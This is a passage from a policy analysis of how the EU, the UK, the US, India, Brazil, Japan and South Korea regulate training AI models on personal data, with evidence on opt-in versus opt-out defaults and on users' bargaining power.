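The European AI Forum, an industry association, reads the Commission's draft in almost the opposite way. In *Digital Omnibus on Data* (2026), the Forum denies that Article 88c creates an "AI exception" and says the article gives legal certainty to established practice. Companies would still have to apply the balancing test case by case, and people could still object.

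The wording supports the Forum on the main point. It says a company "may" rely on legitimate interest unless other people's interests override it, so processing is not automatically lawful. The Council's version keeps this test. Developers also already rely on legitimate interest to scrape old posts and data about strangers, so the proposal would not introduce either practice.

noyb is on firmer ground about the safeguards. It points out that the Council's references to Article 21 and to Article 24, which requires companies to organise their compliance, largely repeat duties that already exist. The Forum had defended the Commission's draft partly because a company could not override an objection for commercial or operational reasons. The Council removed that advantage, so the Forum's argument is weaker for Article 88bis than for the text it was written about.

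The claim that Article 88bis only records existing practice also implies that the article is unnecessary, as the EDPB and the EDPS concluded. But courts usually assume that legislators meant a new provision to have some effect, so a company could argue that the article was meant to tip the balance in its favour. The Cologne court has already drawn a similar inference from the AI Act, and an article on AI inside the GDPR would support that inference much better.

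The effect, which noyb exaggerates and the Forum plays down, may therefore be greatest in close cases. Parliament could reduce the risk by adding a sentence saying that the article creates no presumption in favour of the controller.

Another concern is the article's scope, which covers the operation of AI as well as its development and is not limited to language models. noyb fears that a company could invoke the article for any project with an AI component. Each project would still have to pass the balancing test, but legislators would have endorsed a whole category of technology without distinguishing a translation tool from a system that rates job applicants.

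The two sides also disagree about who would benefit. The Forum argues that legal uncertainty drives European start-ups to train models abroad, but it gives no figures or named examples in its discussion of Article 88c. Moving the computers abroad would not help much, because the GDPR applies to companies established in the EU wherever they process data. noyb expects the largest American companies to gain most, since they already hold the most data and have the money to use it. That seems likely for first-party data such as posts and chats, which a start-up does not have, but the advantage is smaller for scraped data because anyone can collect public pages.

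### Korff's warning about pseudonymised data

Douwe Korff, an emeritus professor of international law, argues in an October 2026 paper that the GDPR, as courts and regulators interpret it, already sets strict limits on automated decisions by AI. He also thinks that exceptions in the AI Act weaken the rules on sensitive data and on reusing data for new purposes where people need those rules most. The law firm that commissioned the paper summarises its conclusions in Lawgent's *Douwe Korff om träningsdata till AI och EU-rätten* (2026).

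These conclusions do not settle whether Article 88bis is a general permission. Korff's strongest criticism is of the Commission's plan to change the definition of personal data. Information would no longer count as personal for a company that could not reasonably identify the person, even if somebody else could. Korff warns that this would fundamentally undermine data protection in the EU, and welcomes the plan's withdrawal but cautions that attempts to revive it continue.

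The Council kept the existing definition of personal data but included part of the idea in a new Article 25a. The article covers pseudonymised data, in which codes or other substitutes replace names. Cornelißen explains that such data would not be personal for a third party that cannot identify the people in it. If that party passed the data to someone who can identify them, the GDPR would apply again.

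For training, this could matter more than Article 88bis. A company that relies on legitimate interest must at least apply the balancing test and accept objections. If a developer bought a pseudonymised archive of forum posts and could show it was unable to identify the authors, the GDPR would not apply to its use of the archive. The authors would have no right to object, and the ban on processing sensitive data would not protect them.

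That will probably be difficult to show for ordinary writing. Replacing the woman's nickname with a number leaves her town, former employer and job loss in the text, which may be enough to identify her. The effect of Article 25a will therefore depend on how strictly regulators judge a developer's ability to identify someone. The Council wants the EDPB to explain what effective pseudonymisation requires.

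## Rules in the United Kingdom, the United States, India, Brazil and East Asia

The UK, Brazil and South Korea apply a legitimate interest test much like the GDPR's to decide whether a company may train on personal data from the public web, or on users' chats without asking them. The United States has no general rule, India allows only a closed list of uses without consent, and Japan has passed a special exception that covers AI training.

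### United Kingdom

The UK kept the GDPR as domestic law when it left the EU, so a company there still needs a legal basis to process personal data. The ICO, the country's data protection regulator, considers legitimate interest the only basis available for scraped data under current practices. In *The lawful basis for web scraping to train generative AI models*, its response to a 2024 consultation, the ICO rules out consent partly because developers have no relationship with the people whose data they scrape. It also says people could hardly withdraw consent if removing their data meant retraining the model.

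The argument about withdrawal would also count against opt-in for chats, but the ICO applies it only to scraping. A chatbot provider can at least find a user's chats and leave them out of the next model.

The consultation changed the ICO's view of necessity. The ICO had first assumed that most generative AI training needed scraped data. Respondents, many from the creative industries, then pointed to alternatives, such as personal data that publishers collect directly from people and openly license. The ICO now expects developers to explain why they cannot use such sources.

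The ICO is also sceptical about the balancing test. It calls scraping for AI "invisible" processing, and found that many developers were not giving people the information the law requires. A developer whose poor notices prevent people from using their rights will probably fail the test. Respondents suggested many technical safeguards, but the ICO received too little verifiable evidence to judge whether they work. It wants developers to count financial harm, for example to a fashion model who loses work to an AI-generated double.

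In May 2026 the law firm EM Law (2026) described this position as seemingly unchanged, but Parliament had by then amended related law. According to Hogan Lovells' *AI and Automated Decision-Making in the UK (Part I)*, the reforms in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 give organisations much more freedom to reuse personal data for AI training. This mainly helps companies that already hold data, such as a provider that collected chats to answer them. The provider still needs a legal basis for the training.

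The Act also added a seventh legal basis for a list of "recognised legitimate interests", which require no balancing test. Bevan Brittan's *Data Matters April 2026* (2026) gives national and public security as examples. Commercial AI training is not on the list, although ministers can add new interests by regulation.

UK law has no separate rule for chats, so a provider that does not ask for consent would normally have to rely on legitimate interest and respect the right to object. The ICO has dealt with the large platforms case by case. In September 2024 Meta resumed its plan to train on British adults' public posts after simplifying its objection form, and the ICO stressed that it had not approved the plan. The ICO's *Millions of UK AI users* (2026) credits the regulator's work with changes to generative AI products at Microsoft, LinkedIn and Meta, including pauses in processing until the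 companies could meet their legal obligations.

#### Ten developers and an unsolved problem

In 2025 the ICO began supervising 11 developers of large AI models, which it chose for their market share, use of risky training data and likelihood of breaking the rules. On 8 October 2026 it announced that ten of them had changed how they handle personal data or promised to (Stan, 2026, *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents*). The ten include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The ICO had paused its work with the eleventh, xAI, after opening a formal investigation into the company's chatbot, Grok.

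The published examples are modest changes that make it easier to learn about the training but don't require a company to ask people's permission first. According to Privacy Laws & Business' *ICO makes ten leading AI companies change course*, Anthropic now explains to people who don't use its products why it processes their data at each stage of model development. Apple promised to add details of its purposes and filters to its privacy documents and its legitimate interest assessment.

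The ICO also acknowledged that current training practices make it technically difficult to comply with UK data protection law, and said it was raising "these boundaries of the law" with the government. Its statement leaves open both enforcement and a change in the law, but developers may reasonably conclude that the ICO does not intend to stop ordinary training in the meantime.

Special category data is the hardest part. Jameson calls it "a known problem without a solution" in *Mind the gap*, a comparison of British and EU expectations, because no exception in Article 9 fits model development well. The EDPB's draft answer, which relies on a comparison with search engines, does not bind the ICO.

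Regulations in force since 12 May 2026 require the ICO to write a code of practice on AI and automated decisions, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Data Protection Act (Code of Practice on Artificial Intelligence and Automated Decision-Making)*. Arnold & Porter's *UK ICO’s New Statutory Duty to Produce an AI Code of Practice* (2026) reported in August that the ICO was still preparing the code. On 13 November, the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026) listed its AI guidance as forthcoming.

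### United States

The United States has no comprehensive federal privacy statute (Darapaneni, Padmaja and Chaithra, *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, 2026). Companies that train on personal data must instead comply with state laws, sector-specific rules and the general ban on unfair or deceptive business practices.

#### California's opt-out

The California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA), the best-known state law, lets people opt out of the sale of their personal information and of its "sharing", which the Act defines as disclosure for advertising based on a person's activity across different services. A chatbot company that trains a model on its own users' chats does neither, so users cannot use this right to stop the training. They could use it to stop the company from selling their chats to another developer.

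The Act lets a business use personal information only in ways that are reasonably necessary and proportionate to the purpose for which it was collected, or to another disclosed purpose that fits the context. The Act's regulations require consent for uses that people could not reasonably expect. Someone could argue that training on a conversation about a friend's multiple sclerosis is such a use. A company would reply that its privacy policy mentions training and that most chatbot companies do the same.

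The CCPA gives scrapers much more freedom, because its definition of personal information excludes most "publicly available" information. This covers information that a business reasonably believes the person lawfully made available to the general public, or that comes from widely distributed media. The woman who wrote about her job on an open cycling forum in 2009 made her post public herself, so the Act probably wouldn't restrict a developer's use of it. Her former colleague published nothing, so the exemption covers information about him only if an obscure forum counts as widely distributed media, which is far from clear.

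Some other states are stricter about sensitive data. Virginia and Colorado, for example, require consent before a company processes information about someone's health. Connecticut requires companies covered by its privacy law to disclose whether they use personal data to train large language models.

#### Broken promises and deleted models

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the federal ban on unfair and deceptive practices, can act when a company breaks its own promises about data. In February 2024 it warned that a company might break the law if it began using people's data for AI training and told them only through a quiet, retroactive change to its terms. The FTC had applied the same principle in 2004, when it brought a case against Gateway Learning, which had promised not to pass on customers' details, then rented them out and rewrote its policy.

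This protects chats that people wrote under an earlier promise not to train on them. It does much less for new chats, since a company can clearly announce that it will train on them and then do so. It also doesn't apply to a company that never made such a promise.

The FTC has a remedy that European authorities have hardly used against AI developers, an order to delete the model as well as the data:

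| Case | What the company did, according to the FTC | What it had to delete |
|---|---|---|
| Cambridge Analytica (2019) | Deceived Facebook users to collect their data for political profiling | The data and any algorithms derived from it |
| Everalbum (2021) | Misled users of a photo app about face recognition and kept photos from deactivated accounts | Photos from deactivated accounts and the models it had developed with users' photos |
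| WW International (2022) | Collected children's data in a weight-loss app without parental consent | The children's data and any algorithms derived from it |

Such an order destroys the whole model, so no one has to find one person's data inside it. It also removes the company's reason to train first and pay a fine later. But none of these three cases concerned a large language model, and destroying one would cost far more than destroying a photo app's face recognition. Everalbum and WW International also settled, so no court had to decide how far the FTC's power goes. A developer facing the loss of its main product would be much more likely to contest the order in court.

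#### Bills that would require consent

Members of Congress have proposed opt-in laws. Senators Ben Ray Luján and Peter Welch introduced the AI CONSENT Act in 2024. It would have directed the FTC to require online platforms to obtain people's express, informed consent before using their data for training. The bill lapsed when that Congress ended.

In July 2025 Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the AI Accountability and Personal Data Protection Act. It would let people sue companies that use their personal data or copyrighted works to train AI without express prior consent, so they would not have to wait for the FTC to act. The bill will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

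Requiring consent for all personal data would face the same obstacle as in Europe, since scrapers cannot ask everyone. The 2024 bill, aimed at platforms, would have been easier to comply with. The 2025 bill could give the friend with multiple sclerosis a claim, but the friend would have to find out that the data was in the training set and prove it.

### India

India's Digital Personal Data Protection Act 2023 comes closest to a general opt-in law for chats, but it does not protect personal data on much of the public web.

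Under the Act, a company may process personal data only with consent or for one of the "legitimate uses" in section 7. This closed list includes state benefits, legal obligations, medical emergencies, disasters and certain employment purposes. These uses have little in common with legitimate interest under the GDPR. The Act contains no balancing test, so a company cannot add its own business interest to the list, however strong its safeguards.

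One item on the list covers data that a person voluntarily gives for a specified purpose without indicating that they do not consent to its use. When the man asks a chatbot how to support his friend, that purpose is to get an answer, so a provider that also wants to train on the question would need his consent. Under section 6, consent must be free, specific, informed, unconditional and unambiguous, and given through a clear affirmative action, so a setting that is on by default would not be enough.

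The Act does not apply to personal data that people have made public themselves, or that someone else has published under a legal duty. The Act's example is a person who makes her data public while blogging her views on social media. A developer may therefore scrape the cyclist's post without getting her consent, carrying out a balancing test or honouring her objection. In the EU, she would at least have a right to object.

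The exemption depends on who published the data. The colleague the cyclist named did not publish it himself, so the developer would need his consent or one of the listed uses. Read literally, the Act can therefore exempt only part of a post. Forums contain many statements about other people, and a scraper can rarely tell from a sentence who first made a fact public.

A developer might try to avoid this by using the exemption for research and statistics, which applies if the company does not use the data to make decisions about particular people and follows official standards. Training a commercial chatbot probably does not count as research, and it would be odd if the exemption made the closed list redundant.

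India's government issued the detailed rules in November 2025 and gave companies until May 2027 to prepare for the main duties, so the rules matter more for future training than for past training. The Act also faces a constitutional challenge (Darapaneni et al.).

### Brazil

Brazil's General Data Protection Law resembles the GDPR and accepts legitimate interest as a legal basis, except for sensitive data. It waives consent for data that people have manifestly made public, but they keep their other rights, and companies must still follow the law's principles. Such data therefore stays within the law's scope, unlike in India.

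Brazil's National Data Protection Authority (ANPD) applied these rules to Meta in 2024. Meta's new privacy policy, which took effect on 26 June, allowed it to train generative AI on Brazilians' public posts. On 2 July the ANPD ordered Meta to stop or face a daily fine of 50,000 reais. The ANPD suspected that legitimate interest was an unsuitable basis because the posts could include sensitive data. It also objected that Meta had informed people poorly, made it too hard to refuse and failed to protect children's data adequately. Meta responded by switching off some of its generative AI features in Brazil.

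The ANPD lifted the ban on 30 August, after Meta agreed to a compliance plan. Meta did not have to ask for consent, but it had to notify users by email and in its apps, provide a simpler objection form, let people without accounts object, and leave out the data of users under 18.

The ANPD issued a formal order with published reasons, and its intervention lasted about two months. The Irish regulator negotiated with Meta, which paused its European plans for almost a year during the talks. Both interventions ended with better notices and an easier way to refuse, which suggests that the choice between an order and negotiation affects how much the public learns more than it affects the final terms.

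The Brazilian order concerned posts, not private chats. A chatbot provider with similar safeguards could argue that it has a legitimate interest in training on chats, but Brazilian law does not allow sensitive data, such as a friend's diagnosis mentioned in a chat, to be processed on that basis.

### Japan

Under Japan's Act on the Protection of Personal Information, a company generally does not need consent to collect and use personal data, as long as it specifies its purpose and informs people of it. According to A&O Shearman's *Amendments to the Act on the Protection of Personal Information promulgated* (2026), the main exceptions are when a company obtains sensitive data, gives personal data to a third party, transfers it abroad or changes its stated purpose.

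A chatbot provider can therefore train on ordinary chats without asking if it names training as a purpose from the start, but it may need consent if it adds training later. Sensitive data is the main difficulty for both chats and scraping. In June 2023 Japan's Personal Information Protection Commission warned OpenAI not to obtain sensitive data without consent, and told it to reduce the amount it collected and remove what it found before training.

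On 10 July 2026 the Japanese parliament passed amendments that relax these rules, according to PwC Legal Japan's *Amendments to Japan's Act on the Protection of Personal Information* (2026). They create an exception for "statistical creation", which covers using large datasets to train AI. A company may give personal data to another company for this purpose without consent if the risk to individuals is low and the Commission's rules specify the activity.

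The exception also covers scraping. Legal 500's *Proposed Amendments to the Act on the Protection of Personal Information (APPI)* explains that developers had been unsure whether they could collect public pages that contain sensitive data. While the amendments were still a bill, the International Bar Association's *Japan's 2025–2026 reforms of health data, AI and clinical research* described a provision that would let developers collect such pages without consent to produce statistical or general analytical results.

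In return, companies must publish what they are doing, and the bill required a written agreement between the company supplying the data and the one receiving it. The recipient may use the data only within the published scope and may not pass it on.

Members of parliament argued most about the use of sensitive data. The exception can cover medical histories together with names and addresses, according to *令和８年改正個人情報保護法案 国会審議状況のご報告* (渡邉 [Watanabe], 2026), a lawyer's account of the debates. The lower house attached 14 non-binding requests to the bill.

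A language model can sometimes reproduce its training data, so its output may reveal information about individuals, even though the word "statistical" suggests otherwise. The Commission could require developers to test for memorisation before it treats their training as low-risk.

The new penalties may not deter developers much. The Commission will be able to impose a surcharge only if the violation affected more than 1,000 people and caused significant harm, and the company received money or another benefit in return and failed to take reasonable care. The surcharge will correspond to what the company received, which is easy to calculate if it sold a database but much harder if it trained a chatbot on one.

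The exception has not yet taken effect, and the government must bring it into force by 17 July 2028. Even then, it may not cover what a user says about a friend's illness in a private chat, because the bill's rule on obtaining sensitive data concerned publicly available information.

### South Korea

South Korea has relaxed its approach mainly through guidance. Its Personal Information Protection Act lets a company process personal data for its legitimate interests if those interests "clearly" take priority over the person's rights, which sounds stricter than the GDPR's test. In July 2024 the Personal Information Protection Commission published a guide on how developers could use this basis for public data.

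The guide requires a legitimate purpose, necessity and a favourable balance of interests. It suggests safeguards such as filtering out identifiers, removing duplicates, testing the model for leaks and telling people where the data came from. Developers may choose whichever combination suits their system. This makes the guide practical for small companies, but it also makes it harder for outsiders to tell when a developer has done too little.

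The Commission had been much firmer about private conversations. In 2021 it fined Scatter Lab, maker of the chatbot Lee Luda, 103.3 million won (then a little over $90,000). Scatter Lab had trained the chatbot on billions of messages from about 600,000 people, obtained through apps that analysed users' relationships. Its privacy policy mentioned developing new services, but the Commission decided that logging in did not mean users had agreed to have their messages used for a chatbot, and that they could not have expected it.

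Each message came from a conversation with another person, who may never have used the apps. The case shows that a general phrase about new services can justify little. But a chatbot company can describe training much more clearly, and its users know they are writing to an AI system, so the case does not establish that every provider must ask before training.

Members of South Korea's National Assembly proposed a more permissive rule in 2025. It would let companies train AI without new consent on personal data they had lawfully collected for another purpose, if the Commission approved the project and its safeguards. Prior approval would give the regulator more control than a legitimate interest test, which companies carry out themselves.

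### The answers compared

| Country | May a company train on public web data without asking? | May it train on a person's chats without asking? |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Yes, if it passes the legitimate interest test; sensitive data remains unresolved | Possibly, on the same basis and with a right to object |
| United States | Mostly yes; California exempts most public information from its privacy law | Mostly yes, unless it breaks a promise or a state's rules on sensitive data |
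| India, once the main duties apply | Yes for what people published themselves; otherwise generally no | No |
| Brazil | Yes, if it can justify a legitimate interest; sensitive data needs another basis | Possibly for ordinary data, on the same basis |
| Japan | Yes for ordinary data with a stated purpose; the 2026 exception will extend this to some sensitive data | Yes for ordinary data if training was a stated purpose; sensitive data generally needs consent |
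| South Korea | Yes, if its interest clearly takes priority and it has suitable safeguards | Sometimes, but a vague clause about new services is not enough |

In all six countries, a company can train on at least some of what people have published about themselves without asking them first. Their rules differ much more on private chats and on what one person reveals about another.

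## How defaults and bargaining power shape the outcome

Where companies may train on personal data without asking, they decide what happens to the data of people who do nothing. Most users are in this group, because few people change a default setting, even one they dislike. Those who do refuse have little bargaining power, because a company can train almost as good a model without any one person's data.

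### What users say they want

The clearest figures on users' wishes come from noyb, which had already threatened Meta with an injunction when it commissioned the Gallup Institute to survey 1,000 Meta users in Germany. noyb published the results in August 2025, about ten weeks after Meta's training began. According to its *only 7% of users want Meta to use their personal data* (2025), 7% of respondents wanted Meta to use their data for AI and 27% had never heard of the plans. If those 27% have no settled view, the remaining 66% are against.

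noyb had an interest in the answer, and "wanting" training is a high bar, since someone who does not want it may still put up with it. noyb also stretches its data. It concludes that about 68 million people in the EU never heard of the change, but 27% of the 274 million users it counts would be about 74 million, and a German sample says little about Spain or Poland.

The survey is more useful for showing what people noticed. Only 40% of Instagram users remembered the notice in the app, and 39% of Facebook users remembered the email. Among people aged 16 to 30, 21% remembered Meta telling them, compared with 48% of those over 60. Some of those who didn't remember had probably seen a notice and forgotten it. Still, the Cologne court held that users could expect the training from June 2024, and a year later more than a quarter of the sample did not know about it.

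Chatbot users seem to know even less. *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents* (Grosse and Ebert, 2025) surveyed 906 British adults who used a chatbot at least weekly. Of these, 53.8% did not know that providers could use their data to improve a model, and another 10.5% believed that providers did not. Only 14.1% knew they could opt out, while 76.5% were unsure. Awareness has probably risen since the survey in mid-2024, if only because Anthropic showed every user a window about training.

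Users can be unaware of how their chats are used and still care about their privacy. *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (2025) found that 82% of respondents considered chatbot data sensitive or highly sensitive, more so than their emails or their religious and political views. Whether a company had asked for consent significantly affected how concerned they were about its handling of chats.

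### What users do

No large chatbot provider appears to publish the share of its users who opt out of training. OpenAI must be able to calculate it, because *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) excluded those users from its sample of about 1.1 million conversations. This respects their choice but may skew the results. The study found that only 1.9% of messages concerned relationships and personal reflection, and people who discuss such things may be more likely than others to opt out.

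The nearest substitute is *The Impact of Security and Privacy Controls on Users' Emotional Engagement* (2026), a study of people who use chatbots for emotional support. Among participants shown a training opt-out, 14% said they had used one in earlier emotional conversations. These are the chats people would most want to keep private, so the rate for ordinary chats could well be lower.

The same study found that participants were much less willing to use a chatbot that offered a training opt-out than one that let them delete their chats. Many were confused about how training works. Some people also presumably don't think about training until they see an opt-out. A provider that advertises the setting may therefore lose users to one that doesn't mention it.

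### Experiments with defaults

In *Defaults, Framing and Privacy* (2002), the marketing researchers Eric Johnson, Steven Bellman and Gerald Lohse asked people who had taken an online health survey whether they wanted to hear about further surveys. About 48% agreed when they had to tick a box to be contacted, and about 96% when they had to tick a box not to be contacted. A year later, Johnson and Daniel Goldstein found a similar gap in an online experiment on organ donation, in which 42% of participants agreed to be donors under opt-in and 82% under opt-out. When participants had to choose and nothing was preselected, 79% agreed.

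People tend to keep the default for several reasons. Changing a setting takes effort, and people put it off. Some take the default as a recommendation. People also tend to feel a loss more strongly than an equal gain. Many chatbot users don't know that the setting exists.

The organ donation result shows that opt-in doesn't always reflect people's wishes better than opt-out. When everyone had to choose, the answers were close to those under opt-out, so the opt-in default misrepresented people's wishes. The noyb survey suggests that for AI training, opt-out would misrepresent them instead, but this depends on people's current views of training, which could change.

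A more recent experiment measured the effect in money. In *Choice Architecture, Privacy Valuations, and Selection Bias in Consumer Data*, Lin and Strulov-Shlain (2023) asked 5,028 American Facebook users how much they would want to be paid for sharing their posts, likes, lists of friends and other data with researchers and advertisers. Participants answered yes or no to each price on a list. "Yes" was preselected for one group (opt-out), "no" for another (opt-in), and neither for a third. A computer then drew a random price, and some participants really sold their data, so nobody could gain by misstating what it was worth to them.

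Participants asked for 14% to 21% more money for their data under opt-in than under opt-out. The range of prices they were shown had a larger effect. People who saw prices from $0 to $50 valued their data 37% to 53% lower than people who saw $50 to $100. Participants refused to sell at any price in 18% of their answers, but only 3.7% of participants refused for all five kinds of data. Most people apparently care about privacy but don't treat it as absolute, which is a problem for any consent screen that offers a single yes or no for everything.

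In *Privacy Concerns and Willingness to Adopt AI Products*, Brandimarte, Gutmann and colleagues (2026) asked 1,734 people in the United States and Europe whether they would use an imaginary AI app that reads a user's email to help with writing. Whether the app was on or off by default made no significant difference to their answers. Participants were 8 to 11 percentage points more willing to use it if the data would be stored in the EU rather than in Hong Kong.

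These results contradict the older ones less than they seem to. Both newer experiments made every participant read and answer a question, whereas a default in a real app mainly affects people who never open the settings. The gap between website builders that block AI crawlers by default and those that leave the choice to their customers is far larger than any difference in these experiments. However, Brandimarte and colleagues suggest that people who are paying attention care more about legal protection than about which box is ticked.

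### One million users

To see how much the default could matter, suppose an opt-out platform has 1,000,000 users whose views match noyb's survey, so that 70,000 want training, 660,000 do not and 270,000 have no clear view. If 10% of the opponents opt out, the platform excludes those 66,000 and trains on the data of the other 594,000 against their wishes. Nobody knows the true opt-out rate, but 10% seems reasonable given that 14% of British users knew they could opt out.

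Under opt-in, the likely mistake is to leave out willing people who never get round to saying yes. At worst, this excludes all 70,000 of them. Opt-out makes no more mistakes than this only if at least 590,000 of the 660,000 opponents, or about 89%, opt out.

| Default and behaviour | Included against their wishes | Willing but left out |
|---|---|---|
| Opt-in, no willing user acts | 0 | 70,000 |
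| Opt-in, half of the willing users act | 0 | 35,000 |
| Opt-out, 10% of opponents act | 594,000 | 0 |
| Opt-out, half of the opponents act | 330,000 | 0 |
| Opt-out, about 89% of opponents act | About 70,000 | 0 |

The result does not depend much on the 270,000 people without a clear view. If they split in the same proportions as everyone else, 89% of opponents would still have to opt out for opt-out to match opt-in. If they all favoured training, opt-in could leave out 340,000 willing people, and opt-out would match it once 48% of opponents opted out. That is still several times the share of people who seem to use such settings.

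The comparison depends on people being able to refuse to opt in without cost or pressure. If 90% of the opponents clicked "yes" just to close a window, opt-in would also include 594,000 people against their wishes. Nearly everyone agrees on websites where the alternative is to pay, which suggests that this could happen.

A head count also gives every mistake the same weight, although some do much more harm than others. An opponent whose data is included may be mildly annoyed or may be hiding from a violent former partner, while a willing person who is left out loses very little. If 10% of opponents opt out, an opt-out system is better only if leaving out one willing person is more than eight times as bad as including one unwilling person, which is hard to believe if only those two people matter.

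Training on posts also affects the friends and colleagues who appear in them, who are not asked for consent under either default. The main argument for opt-out is that under opt-in the platform would have at most 70,000 people's posts to train on instead of 934,000, which could make the model worse for everyone who uses it, including those who objected.

### Who says yes, and how they behave afterwards

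Opt-in may also produce a less representative dataset. In noyb's survey, 10% of men and 4% of women wanted Meta to use their data. If exactly these people opted in on a platform with equal numbers of men and women, about 71% of contributors would be men. A model trained on their data might handle women's writing and questions less well.

A large dataset can still be unbalanced. Lin and Strulov-Shlain found that participants who put a low value on their data tended to be younger, poorer and less educated, and that the default and the range of prices also influenced them more. A company that designs its request to get as much data as possible may therefore collect even more from people who were already over-represented. In simulations based on the experiment, choosing the least skewed design instead reduced the skew by 46.5% on average and the amount of data by only 7.7%. The skew also shrinks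 if almost everyone takes part, which strengthens the case for opt-out.

People may also behave differently once they know they are training an AI system. Several experiments have tested this with the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If the second player rejects it, neither gets anything. Someone who cared only about money would accept even $1, but many people reject offers they find unfair.

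*The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2024) reports five such studies, in which the researchers told some players that their choices would train an AI. Each study had roughly 200 to 300 participants, according to *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*, an account by the researchers' university, WashU. Players who believed they were training an AI held out for a fair share more often, even though this cost them money. They continued to do so after the researchers told them the training had ended. In related experiments, reported in *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI*, people made this sacrifice even for an AI they would never encounter.

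Those players had no say in whether their choices trained the AI. *Opting In?* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2026), by the same researchers, let some participants decide and offered some of them information about how the training would work. Most opted in, and most did not read the information. People who agreed without reading it played like people who knew nothing about any training, while those who read it rejected more unfair offers. In a second experiment, a detailed explanation had about the same effect as a brief one, and people spent a similar amount of time reading each.

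Participants chose whether to read, so reading may not have changed their behaviour. Those who read may have cared more about fairness to begin with. Either way, the developer has the same practical problem, because the dataset mixes two groups who behave differently and may not record who belongs to which.

The rate of agreement was also much higher than noyb's 7%. Letting researchers use a few choices in a game is a much smaller matter than giving Meta years of posts, so the two figures do not measure the same thing. But they suggest that an opt-in for AI training could attract far more than 7% of users if the request were modest, and that many of those who agreed would not know what they had agreed to.

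Outside the laboratory, people can respond by contributing less. Peukert, Abeillon and colleagues (2024), in *AI and the Dynamic Supply of Training Data*, studied photographers on the image site Unsplash after it released a dataset of 25,000 pictures for AI development. Photographers whose work was in the dataset left the site at a higher rate than others and uploaded fewer new pictures. A platform that trains without asking may get more data now but less later, although a later drop is less likely on a social network that people can't easily leave.

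### Why users have so little leverage

Few people read the terms they accept. For *The Biggest Lie on the Internet* (2020), Jonathan Obar and Anne Oeldorf-Hirsch had 543 students sign up for a fictitious social network. About three quarters skipped the privacy policy, and 98% missed a clause in the terms of service that required them to hand over their first-born child.

Companies change their terms, so even a careful reader would have to keep checking them. In September 2024, LinkedIn opted hundreds of millions of users outside Europe into AI training, as Fortune (2024) reported. A year later, the update that ended Anthropic's opt-in rule also added device location to the data the company collects automatically, according to *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage* (Wheeler, 2025). Users who focused on the training switch could easily have missed that addition.

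People who want to refuse then have to find out how. A study by the privacy group EPIC found that Google, Meta and OpenAI had no clear links on their homepages or in their privacy policies to their forms for opting out of data sharing, according to an article reproduced in EPIC's *AI firms use same deceptive opt-out tactics as data brokers* (2026).

Where users live often matters more than their own efforts. Open Terms Archive's *Trends in AI data collection by Big Tech and regulatory responses* reports that when Meta began using people's conversations with its AI to personalise adverts and content, it left out the EU, the UK and South Korea, and offered users elsewhere no way to opt out. Europeans were spared because their regulators could make the change expensive for Meta, not because they had bargained harder than Americans.

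People who leave a platform to avoid bad terms lose their contacts, their audience or their work. *Secondary Stakeholders in AI* (2025) describes "reluctant data contributors", who would withdraw their data from AI training if they had the information and the opportunity. Interviewees said they could not refuse without leaving the platform. One, Maddie, realised that all her public writing, including her research blogs, was now training data and that she had no say in it. Another, Sabrina, objected to anyone treating her continued work on a platform as consent. Such interviews can't show how common these feelings are, but they explain why a company should not treat users' staying as strong evidence of consent.

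Leaving also does nothing about finished models, so the threat to leave is weakest for the people who have contributed most.

OpenAI gives businesses an opt-in that it does not offer individuals, probably in part because businesses can bargain. A large employer can compare offers, insist on a clause in the contract and take thousands of accounts elsewhere. Its data may also include trade secrets, and it can afford to sue if they leak. OpenAI's opt-in for businesses also weakens the argument that opt-in is unworkable for chats.

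Old first-party data, such as Meta's nearly two decades of Facebook posts, gives platforms an advantage over both competitors and users. The supply of new data is also growing fast. Chatterji and colleagues count about 2.6 billion messages a day on ChatGPT's consumer plans in June 2025, almost six times as many as a year earlier. Better models attract more users, who supply more chats.

A strict consent rule might strengthen the lead of large companies. The economists James Campbell, Avi Goldfarb and Catherine Tucker argue in *Privacy Regulation and Market Structure* (2015) that consent requirements can favour large firms with many services, because people would rather give one permission to a company they already use than a new one to each small competitor. An opt-in law that covered only new training would also let existing companies keep whatever their models had already learned from data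 used by default. That is a good reason to worry about how such a law treats old data, but a weaker reason to avoid opt-in, because the same companies built up their lead under the present rules.

### When other people's data gives you away

Even with clear terms and real alternatives, an individual would have little bargaining power, because other people's data reveals so much about them. In *Too Much Data* (2022), the economists Daron Acemoglu, Ali Makhdoumi, Azarakhsh Malekian and Asuman Ozdaglar model this problem. A platform buys data to estimate some trait of each user, such as a taste or a health risk. Users dislike this to different degrees. Since their traits are correlated, each person who sells data also improves the platform's estimate of the others.

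Suppose the platform has two users whose traits have a correlation of *ρ*. Each trait has a variance of 1, which measures the platform's uncertainty before it sees any data. If the platform learns the first person's trait exactly, it can explain a share *ρ*² of the variance in the second person's trait. At a correlation of 0.8, that share is 0.8² = 0.64, so 64% of the uncertainty about the second person disappears before she decides whether to share her own data.

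Her refusal now protects only the remaining 36%. Suppose she would have wanted $100 to reveal the trait completely, and her loss is proportional to what the platform learns. She has already lost $64 worth of privacy without compensation, and she would gain by selling the rest for anything above $36. If she does sell, her data reveals information about the first person in the same way, so his price falls too. An observer who saw only these low prices might conclude that neither of them cared much about privacy.

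Voluntary sales can even leave people worse off overall. Suppose a platform gains $100 from fully learning either person's trait. The first person would accept $50 for his data, and the second would want $200 for hers. The platform buys his data for $50, which also reveals 64% of her trait. It gains $100 from what it learns about him and $64 from what it learns about her, for a profit of $114. He breaks even, but she loses $128 (64% of $200) without selling anything, so the three of them together are $14 worse off. The platform does not buy her data because she would want $72 for the remaining 36%, slightly more than the platform would gain from the purchase.

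Acemoglu and colleagues find that competition between platforms does not solve this problem and can make it worse. They also find that data sharing is efficient when people don't value their privacy much, though they still receive too little for their data. The harm comes when someone values their privacy highly but is easy to predict from the data of people who don't.

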